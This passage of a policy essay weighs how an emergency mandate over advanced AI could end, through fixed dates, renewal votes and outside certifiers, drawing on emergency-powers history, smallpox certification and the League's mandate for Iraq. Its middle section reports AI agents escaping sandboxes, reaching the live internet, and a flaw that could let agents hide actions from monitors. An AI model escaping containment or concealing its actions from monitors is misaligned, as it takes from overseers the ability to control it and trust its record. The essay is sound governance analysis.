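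Inspection would also become harder once the monopoly ended. During a halt, inspectors mainly have to measure the size of training runs, because every large one is a violation. After a handover, they would have to distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones. Licensed developers would also have large clusters and powerful models, which would shorten breakout time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on computing thresholds because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for a treaty based on safety cases. Finke makes the related point that the tools for checking whether states obey the limits may be of little use for checking whether it is safe to relax them.

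A mandate could therefore require the regime to pass realistic trials before the monopoly ended. A supervised team would hide chips or disguise a forbidden run at a licensed site, without telling the inspectors when, and governments would have to find and stop the violation within the expected breakout time. Inspection could then pass to a permanent body with no right to build AI itself. That body could still enter data centres and question researchers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers. The founders would be ending the monopoly, the most exceptional part of the mandate, but accepting the rest for as long as a secret project could succeed before the world was able to respond.

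## Could a fixed date mark the end?

A fixed date ends a mandate without anyone having to judge how dangerous the world is. Experts could argue for years about whether alignment works or whether inspectors would catch a secret project, but not about whether a date has passed. Under a sunset clause, authority lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it, so nobody has to certify that the mandate should end. Microsoft and OpenAI gained the same certainty when they replaced an AGI milestone in their contract with fixed dates.

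A fixed date would also require an agency that wanted to keep its powers to make a case for them. Without one, it could keep them until its critics assembled a majority. In the draft from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each have a reverse veto. If the draft's halt instead lapsed after five years unless both countries renewed it, either could end it by refusing.

### A date chosen in ignorance

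However, the danger won't rise or fall on a fixed schedule. AISI cites a rate at which the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every four months. After five years at that rate, or 15 doublings, tasks would be 32,768 times as long, and a system that can do one hour of a person's work today would be able to do about 16 working years of it. If the doubling time were seven months, the hour would grow to only about 380 hours, or less than ten working weeks. Founders who chose a five-year term today could not know which rate would hold, or whether the trend would break before the term ended.

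Everyone would know a fixed end date in advance. A government could obey a ban on large training runs for five years while it stockpiled chips and built power stations, then start a run the morning after the ban lapsed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had this weakness. Its main limits on centrifuges were due to end after ten years and those on enriched uranium after fifteen, whatever Iran intended by then. President Obama acknowledged that Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. The United States left the deal in 2018, so nobody learned what would have happened when the limits expired.

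### What happened to temporary powers

The Roman Republic successfully put a time limit on emergency power. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, the republic's ordinary chief executives, to name a dictator with sweeping military and police powers. His term was six months at most, and nobody could renew it. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none stayed past the limit.

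Other checks supported the six-month limit on Roman dictators. A consul could not name himself dictator, so he had a reason to resist creating one. The Senate kept control of the money, and the consuls stayed in office, ready to take back full authority. The Romans appointed no dictators after 202 BC until the general Sulla revived the office in 82 BC. He had just won a civil war, and a new law gave him the post with no time limit. He later resigned by choice, but Julius Caesar took the title for life in 44 BC. The six-month rule had worked only while no dictator commanded more force than the people who expected him to leave. An emergency body that controlled the world's strongest AI systems might be closer to Sulla's position than to that of earlier dictators.

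Modern governments have more often complied with time limits formally while keeping the powers. In November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs, Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let police hold suspects for up to a week without charge and let ministers banish people from Great Britain. The powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament renewed or re-enacted them, with changes, until 2000, when it replaced them with a permanent Terrorism Act. By then the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the Northern Ireland conflict that prompted the original law. Labour, which had voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, was in government when the law became permanent.

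France took two years to make a similar change. It declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. As the last extension was about to run out in 2017, parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into permanent law, as Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* recounts. These powers, which included restricting people's movements and forcing places of worship to close, remained in force after the emergency ended on schedule.

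### America's yearly renewals

The largest body of evidence comes from the United States. The journalist Becky Little reports that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, the oldest of them Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

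There are now around fifty declared emergencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 50, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48. Either total may be out of date, because President Trump declared another emergency in August 2026 over foreign-made equipment in the power grid (Kommersant, *Спецрежимный президент*, 2026).

President Carter declared the oldest national emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, and Trump's renewal in November 2025 was the 46th. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) justifies it on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements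 that freed the hostages. An emergency declared over a crisis now continues because the settlement is unfinished.

Iran is an extreme case among US emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every declaration up to June 2026. Of the first thirty, declared between 1979 and January 2001, six were still in force. Presidents had revoked 22, often after a clear change abroad, such as the end of a war or a dictatorship, though in several cases they moved the powers into a newer emergency. One of the remaining two expired on its date in 2013, a year after a new emergency had covered the same property. The other, from April 1980, seems never to have been renewed or formally ended. At most two of the thirty therefore ended by automatic expiry, and in one of those cases the powers continued under another order.

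The sunset does so little because the person who holds the power also renews it, by signing a notice. In January 2026, for example, President Trump extended an emergency over energy supplies for another year without adding any explanation. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, so Congress now in practice needs two thirds of each house to overcome a president who disagrees (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden already planned to let it end and signed the resolution. Courts often decline to review whether an emergency exists.

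The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver want Congress to set short expiry periods, require its own approval and allow closer judicial review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Requiring congressional approval might change less than reformers hope. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that when senators proposed a similar requirement in 2019, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to still approve most emergencies, though there might be fewer of them or they might be shorter.

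### When a renewal is more than a formality

Renewal risks compound like yearly hazards. A power that survives each renewal with probability *p* survives *n* independent renewals with probability *p*ⁿ. If it must be renewed every year and has a 95% chance each time, it has a 36% chance of lasting twenty years (0.95²⁰). With a 99% chance each time, it has an 82% chance of lasting that long.

Suppose instead that the power comes up for renewal only every five years, with a 95% chance of being renewed each time. Its chance of surviving four votes is 81%, so twenty routine renewals are no stricter a test than four slightly more careful ones. Real renewals also aren't independent. Officials who have signed the same notice ten times can copy the previous one, so *p* may rise the longer the power lasts.

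The same arithmetic applies to a premature handover. If the danger lasts for twenty years and each yearly vote has a 1% chance of failing through deadlock or carelessness, there is an 18% chance that the mandate will lapse while the danger remains. Carelessness has caused a lapse before, when a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018. The outgoing president had renewed it early the year before, and the next notice came too late. Nothing terrible followed, but two months without a legal ban on dangerous training runs could be long enough for someone to start one.

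So what makes *p* depend on whether the power is still needed? The best evidence is a handful of cases in which legislators refused to renew a power or insisted on changing it:

- In Canada, two powers created after the attacks of September 2001, to arrest people preventively and to compel testimony, lapsed in 2007. Opposition parties outnumbered a minority government and voted them down. Parliament restored the powers in 2013.
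- In the United States, the legal basis for collecting telephone records in bulk expired on 1 June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Congress revived the law the next day, but with a ban on bulk collection.
- Texas sets most of its state agencies to expire, usually after twelve years, unless the legislature passes a law to continue them. A commission with its own staff studies each agency first. The legislature has abolished or merged dozens.

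In Canada and the United States, the legislators who voted didn't hold the powers themselves. The American legislators had learned something new since the previous vote and could rewrite the terms. British members of Parliament could only accept or reject a renewal order as a whole, usually after a short debate. Texas gives its legislators a new study and a chance to amend the law. Even so, in 2017 the lieutenant governor used a bill renewing several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, as leverage for unrelated laws, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the board from being abolished.

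All three legislatures could also tolerate a lapse. This September Trump again renewed the national emergency over the September 2001 attacks, and Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on how its financial sanctions became permanent. Nobody decided that they should be, she wrote, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". The reluctance to let a monopoly on AGI lapse would be far stronger. If expiry meant an immediate race between every company with enough chips, even members who thought the danger had nearly passed would vote to renew. They could vote more honestly if the authority passed to an existing successor on expiry, as a Roman dictator's powers went back to the consuls.

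### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed making a state of emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts. He was writing about terrorism and worried that each attack could permanently reduce liberty. Israel, for example, had been under a state of emergency since its creation in 1948, and its parliament could extend it by a simple majority.

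Under his plan, the executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature wasn't sitting. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the vote, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. If the emergency expired, the majority needed to declare a new one would come down on the same timetable.

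Ackerman expected this to change how politicians behaved well before the 80% stage. A president who would soon need the opposition's votes would use the powers more cautiously, and the governing party could no longer campaign as the nation's sole protector. Legislators who had backed the emergency twice could drop their support without looking weak. He thought modern societies were too divided to sustain an 80% majority for long unless the attacks continued. Because the plan would also give the executive more reason to hide its mistakes, he wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and to have immediate access to every document.

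Some lawyers disliked the whole approach. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, called the proposal brave but were sceptical of "elaborate superstructures" meant to reconcile emergency action with a constitution. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, objected that the plan would let governments detain people without individual suspicion, and that it relied on politicians to do work better left to judges. Ackerman had anticipated another worry, that officials with emergency powers will find middling crises to use them on. He answered that attacks would now come too often for courts to repair the damage slowly between them, as they had in the past.

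The greater difficulty for AI is that Ackerman explicitly assumed terrorists could kill a great many people but could not destroy an established democracy, so a country that ended its emergency too soon would survive to declare another. An AGI mandate exists because its founders think they may not get a second chance. Under an 80% rule, 21% of the voters could end the mandate while the danger was as high as ever, and they might include the member best prepared to race.

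In a project with a dominant member, the rule would give the other members more leverage at each renewal. Suppose the United States held 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them, as in Forethought's proposed equity plan with every share voting. The United States could renew the monopoly alone at first, but it would need another 8 percentage points from its partners at the 60% stage, 18 at the 70% stage and 28 at the 80% stage. From the 70% stage onward, the founders' combined 67% would fall short, and they would have to win over other countries or investors. The partners' added leverage could offset some of what they lost once AGI existed. But the United States could still end the monopoly by itself at any vote, so a rising threshold would restrain it only if it wanted to keep the mandate.

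### Short terms, long terms and mixed clauses

Rapid progress favours short terms. If task lengths double every four months, they would grow eightfold over a one-year term, compared with 32,768-fold over a five-year term. But shorter terms would also give members more chances to end the mandate by mistake. If the United States and China each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing to a renewal, both would agree 90% of the time, and a halt that needed five renewals would have only a 60% chance of getting them all. Frequent votes would also give members more opportunities to demand concessions on tariffs or Taiwan in exchange for a renewal.

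A long fixed term gives inspectors time to build a working system and members one large decision to prepare for. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they made it permanent. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain promises on disarmament and a nuclear test ban, which they could hardly have done at annual renewals. However, a 25-year term would suit AI badly because the founders would be setting rules for systems that nobody can yet describe.

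Drafters can also combine a date with an event. For example, a mandate might end five years after AGI arrives or in its twentieth year, whichever is sooner. If AGI arrived in the third year, the mandate would end in the eighth, but if AGI arrived in the nineteenth, the mandate would end only a year later, perhaps at the most dangerous moment. Forethought's 2045 deadline has the same structure, except that the members must agree on new terms by then.

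Changing "sooner" to "later" would guarantee five years of control after AGI, but the mandate could then run indefinitely if AGI never arrived or if the members could not agree that it had. With either wording, someone has to certify that AGI has arrived, which a fixed date alone would not require.

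## Who should certify that the mission is complete?

Unless a mandate ends on a fixed date, someone must certify that its end condition has been met. The obvious candidates are the emergency project itself, the governments that sponsor it, an independent panel of experts, and rival states. The choice is difficult because the people who know a project's systems best usually have the most to gain or lose from the decision.

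| Certifier | Knowledge | Access | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project | Best on its own systems, weaker on everyone else's | Complete at home, little at secret projects elsewhere | Keep its powers, or escape limits on its own work | Answers to sponsors who rely on its reports |
| Political sponsors | Mostly second-hand | Broad, if they know what to ask for | Keep an advantage, avoid blame | Answer to their own voters or ruling parties |
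| Expert panel | Strong on whatever it can examine | Whatever the project or a treaty grants | Protect its reputation, funding and future access | Weak unless it can publish its evidence |
| Rival states | Their own scientists and spies | Little without a treaty | End limits that hurt them, prolong limits that hurt others | Answer to nobody in the countries they judge |

### A project that judges itself

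An agency with a monopoly on advanced AI would lose its budget and importance if it certified that the danger had passed. Its experts might also sincerely overrate a danger they had spent years fighting. Both make it more likely that the handover will come too late. A certifier has the opposite incentive when a finding of safety would free it from a restriction. For example, a company that has stopped training until its safeguards improve loses money and loses ground to its competitors every day until it declares itself ready.

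One body could make both errors at once. Suppose a treaty gives a project a monopoly but forbids it from building systems above a certain capability until the project certifies that its own alignment methods work. The project would have a reason to find its own methods good enough to proceed and everyone else's too dangerous to allow.

OpenAI has paused training twice in 2026 and each time decided for itself when to resume. The first pause came in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The second pause began on 20 September, after the research model described earlier got online through a configuration error. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but it stated no indicator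 for judging this and had no outside certifier.

The second pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet during these tests, but said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That wording does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

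Neither report mentions an outsider who approved the decision. METR and Redwood Research did publish findings on 22 October from a separate pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified the fixes.

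OpenAI's tests were serious, and its decision to resume may have been right, but nobody outside the company could have checked that decision on 1 October.

A private company at least has to answer to the courts. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. An international project that certified itself could therefore face less scrutiny than OpenAI does, unless its founders waived that immunity.

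### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, commercial rights in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on somebody certifying that AGI had arrived. Nobody had to certify that AI had become safe, and AGI would probably arrive nearer the start of the acute risk period than its end. The contract is still a useful case because the parties changed the certifier once and then dropped the role.

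Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to this clause. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Applying this test still required a forecast, because OpenAI could meet it before its systems had earned the money.

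Only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. A declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights, so the board, as certifier, stood to gain from making one early. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would point to some high-performing model and declare AGI prematurely.

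The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several rights depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- The two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
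- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any it built after AGI.

The panel could block a premature declaration, but under the announced terms it had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. This was adequate for the contract because OpenAI had more reason to declare AGI early than late. In an emergency mandate, the same procedure could fail to prevent a late declaration, since a project that preferred to keep its monopoly could avoid a finding by never asking the panel for one. OpenAI's announcement also didn't specify who would appoint the panel, what evidence it would see or how large a majority it would need.

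The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but not an exclusive one. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

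This doesn't prove that the panel would have failed, and it apparently never had a declaration to examine. According to a report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract. But once the companies were negotiating, they chose dates that nobody could dispute. They could accept the risk that the dates would turn out to be wrong, because the result would be that one company had paid the other too much. A badly chosen date for ending an AGI mandate could do far more harm.

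### Evaluators inside the companies

An expert panel needs more than a project's press releases to judge it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. The problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on its models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees.

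Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The four evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November have narrower terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

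| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff whom evaluators may interview | OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides on requests for more access |
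| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

All three evaluators can tell the public if restrictions affected their conclusions. This right matters because readers could otherwise mistake silence about a missing test for a clean result. Transluce will also give its full findings, including those the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

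The other two assessments at OpenAI also have limits. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported this in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this resembles contract work, and concludes that the whole programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

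Anthropic's choice of evaluators has a weakness too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. Yet Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators opposed such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could still do honest work, but a harsh report might put at risk a commercial relationship much larger than the evaluation itself.

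Giving a certifier excellent access doesn't ensure that outsiders can check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving rival developers confidential details that would help them move faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, and an emergency project would have the same one. Its certifying panel might therefore have to announce that the danger had passed without publishing the evidence.

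METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Giving everyone the documents would therefore not have settled the matter.

Experts may also depend on the technology they are judging. When METR and Redwood researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A panel certifying the safety of superintelligent systems would need far more help from AI, perhaps supplied by the project under review.

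A panel's finding may also not change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions. Transluce's published terms, for instance, give it no say in whether OpenAI trains or releases a model. A treaty could at least require governments to vote within a fixed time after a panel reported, and to publicly explain any decision to reject its finding.

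### Sponsors and rivals

The sponsoring governments would have the legal authority to end a mandate, but in judging whether to use it, they would rely on the project for most of what they knew about its systems. The decision would also affect their own power. The United States, with 52% of the votes in Forethought's joint project and perhaps the strongest systems on its soil, would be deciding whether to give up an advantage. Britain also had its own interests at stake when, as the mandatory power, it vouched for Iraq's readiness for independence.

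Governments should still decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts might estimate a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year after the handover, but whether to accept that chance in return for new medicines and an end to the monopoly is a political question that they have no special authority to answer. An end condition can separate these judgments by having governments set the acceptable level of risk before experts estimate the actual level. If governments saw the estimate first, they could set the limit to get the answer they wanted.

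Rival states would bring a different kind of evidence, because nobody would suspect them of going easy on the project. How much their approval is worth depends on what they want. If the odds are even that the danger has passed, a rival's approval raises the probability to

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the chance that the rival would approve if the danger had passed, and *b* is the chance that it would approve if it had not.

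A rival's approval of a handover is stronger evidence that the danger has passed if the rival has reason to refuse. Suppose the probability that the danger has passed is initially 50%. One rival, shut out of advanced AI by the monopoly, is desperate for the monopoly to end. It would approve a handover 95% of the time if the danger had passed and 60% of the time if it had not, so its approval raises the probability only to 61%. Another rival expects to lose the race that would follow a handover. It would approve 70% of the time if the danger had passed and 5% if it had not, so its approval raises the probability to 93%. But the second rival would also refuse 30% of the time when the danger had passed, so requiring its approval could delay a safe handover.

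Under the halt treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China each have a reverse veto, so the side more reluctant to end the halt can keep it in place. Rivals on the UN Security Council were in a similar position when the permanent members had to agree on whether Iraq had disarmed. A refusal would be more useful if the rival had to name the missing evidence, so that others could try to supply it.

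### Ending an attack on a forbidden project

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It gives no certifier for the end of its halt, but it does give certifiers for the end of an attack. If there is credible evidence that someone is working toward ASI, a member state could take "Protective Actions" against them. These include sabotage by computer, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The state must stop without delay once any one of three things happens:

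- The treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden activities have ceased.
- The target gives up or destroys its chips or other assets, with verification.
- The attacking state finds that the threat has abated and informs the agency.

The attacker can therefore end an attack early if it finds that the activities have ceased, but it has to stop once the agency has certified this, even if it disagrees. This removes the usual danger of self-certification, that a body will keep its powers by refusing to declare success.

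However, some conditions are more demanding than others. Inspectors can check whether a training run has stopped. The same article elsewhere requires an attack to cease once the agency verifies "that the threat no longer exists", which is much harder to establish. A government that halted its run but kept 100,000 chips and all its researchers would have stopped training but would arguably still be a threat. In a conflict, each side would probably cite the wording that suited it. The second condition on the list also doesn't specify who would verify it.

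Attackers would have some accountability. They would have to publish the conditions under which they will stop as soon as security permits. The treaty gives no such conditions for ending the halt itself. The agency's Executive Council would review every action and could call for sanctions if it found one unnecessary or disproportionate. It would decide by majority, so a permanent member of the UN Security Council could not veto a finding against itself. If an attacker stopped too soon, other states could complain to the Council or take action themselves.

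Letting any one finding end an attack is sensible because a state can resume the attack if the finding was wrong, but the same rule would be reckless for ending a monopoly. Suppose each of three certifiers independently gives a false all-clear in 5% of dangerous cases and a correct one in 80% of safe cases. If any one of them can end the monopoly, there is a 14% chance that they will end it if the danger persists. If all three must agree, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but they will fail to end it 49% of the time when the danger has passed. Real certifiers would share some evidence and mistakes, so requiring them to agree would offer less protection than these figures suggest.

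### Certifying the end of smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a similar question about smallpox and got the answer right. The last naturally occurring case was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia who fell ill in October 1977. Somalia had concealed cases the year before, so WHO had reason not to rely on each government's word that the disease was gone. It instead required a country where smallpox had recently spread to go at least two years without a case, while searching well enough to have found one. A commission of outside experts then examined the country's records and checked its work in the field.

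A global commission reviewed evidence from around the world and certified on 9 December 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, accepted the finding the following May. Health workers ran the campaign, scientists certified the result, and governments decided how to respond. WHO appointed the commissioners, so they were not fully independent of the campaign they judged, but any doctor in the world could have proved them wrong by finding a patient with smallpox.

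The eradication of smallpox was unusually easy to certify. Nearly everyone who caught the disease developed a rash that villagers could recognise from a picture, and animals didn't carry it. Each case usually led to the next within two or three weeks, so an outbreak could stay hidden for two years only if roughly 35 to 50 successive rounds of infection went unnoticed. A secret AI project, by contrast, might give no visible sign until it succeeded, and nobody knows how long that would take.

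Smallpox also couldn't come back through a new discovery, at least with the science of 1979. AI developers may find cheaper ways to build dangerous systems at any time, so a correct finding that the mission is complete could become false a year later. Governments had little to gain from letting smallpox spread among their own people, but many would like to have the strongest AI.

If the commission had wrongly certified that smallpox was eradicated, doctors could still have contained a new outbreak. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in a building that housed a laboratory studying the virus. She died, but doctors traced and vaccinated her contacts, and only her mother caught the disease from her. WHO kept a reserve of vaccine in case smallpox returned after certification, but there is no equivalent reserve against a misaligned ASI.

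The commission certified only that smallpox had stopped spreading among people. The virus could still be used to do harm. Laboratories still held it, and the Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication campaign in 1958, secretly developed the virus as a weapon. An AI certifier would have to rule out that kind of hidden state programme.

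## What happened when Britain vouched for Iraq's readiness in 1932?

In 1931 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had to judge whether Iraq was ready for independence from Britain. Its advisers stayed in Geneva and relied mostly on what Britain told them, whereas the experts who certified the end of smallpox went into the field to check each country's claims. Iraq became independent in October 1932, and ten months later its army massacred members of a minority that the League had promised to protect.

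### A promise of independence without a test

After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces, governing them under "mandates" from the League of Nations rather than formally annexing them. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and calls their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization". In Iraq and the other former Ottoman territories, foreign tutelage was to last until the people could "stand alone".

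Article 22 did not define standing alone, set a date or specify who would decide. If nobody acted, the mandate continued.

Many Iraqis never wanted British rule, and they rebelled against it in 1920. Britain suppressed the revolt with troops and aircraft, then installed Faisal, a prince from Mecca, as king. Independence was a right that Iraqis claimed, not a danger for an outside body to manage, so the case is a poor guide to how cautious a certifier of AI should be. It is more useful for judging whether written conditions and an expert panel can check a powerful administrator, because the League had both.

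The panel was the Permanent Mandates Commission, which had about ten members, many of them former colonial officials. Most members came from countries that held no mandates. The commission read an annual report from each governing state, questioned its representative and advised the League's Council. It also considered petitions, but inhabitants had to send these through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments.

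The Commission could not investigate in Iraq itself. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) include a report by the Commission's Swiss member, William Rappard, on eight sets of complaints from Kurds in Iraq. After struggling through a "jungle of assertions, denials and explanations", he concluded that without an impartial inquiry the Commission was bound to accept Britain's reassurances.

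### Conditions written after the date

Britain at first promised to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress, but it dropped that condition in November 1929. Admission would end the mandate, so in January 1930 the Council asked the Commission what conditions a territory should generally have to meet before its mandate ended. The Commission did not answer until June 1931. By then, Britain and Iraq had signed a treaty to govern their relations after independence.

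The Council told the Commission to consider the general problem of ending a mandate, not the specific case of Iraq that had raised it. But everyone on the Commission knew that Iraq would come first, when that would happen, and what answer Britain wanted. *The General Principles Governing the Termination of a Mandate* (1932) notes that the members of the subcommittee on the problem came from the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain and Portugal, none of which held a mandate. They therefore had some independence from the governing states, but they had no evidence of their own.

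The Commission decided that readiness was "a question of fact and not of principle", to be settled by careful observation over a sufficient period. It then set five conditions, which had to hold for the whole territory and its population. That autumn it applied them to Iraq in a special report, included in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931).

| Condition | What outsiders could count | What they had to judge | Finding on Iraq |
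|---|---|---|---|
| A settled government and a working administration | Ministries, officials and services | Whether services would continue without British control | Accepted on Britain's word |
| Ability to keep its territory and independence | About 10,000 soldiers, against a planned 15,000 | Whether they could resist an invasion | Not with its own forces, but yes with allies |
| Public peace throughout the territory | 1,025 murders in 1929, up from 700 | Whether the government could control future unrest | Accepted on Britain's word |
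| Adequate finances | Revenue, spending and debts | Whether the state's credit and new currency would hold | Sound at present, with no opinion on the system's solidity |
| Laws and courts that give everyone equal justice | Laws, courts and judges | Whether minorities would get fair trials | Met, subject to improvements and guarantees |

None of the conditions had a threshold. When the German member, Ruppel, brought up the number of murders, Sir Francis Humphrys, Britain's High Commissioner in Iraq, replied that there had been 56 fewer in 1930. There was no agreed figure for how many murders were compatible with public peace.

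A threshold, such as at most 800 murders a year, would have helped only partly, because the Commission would still have taken the count from Britain's annual report. The Council had resolved to judge each territory's readiness only after "a searching investigation", yet the Commission acknowledged that it had never been able to observe Iraq's administration at first hand. It accepted that Iraq had a working government and could keep the peace because Britain said so and it had no information to the contrary. Nearly all its information came from Britain, so it might have had no contrary information even if Iraq had failed both tests.

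The Commission also adopted Britain's standard for independence. Britain had never considered ideal efficiency and stability necessary, or expected Iraq to match the most developed countries from the start, and the Commission called this view sound. Requiring perfection would have been unfair to Iraqis, since many independent states would have failed too. But Britain wanted a favourable finding, and it had supplied both the evidence and the standard used to judge it.

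### An ally that kept its bases

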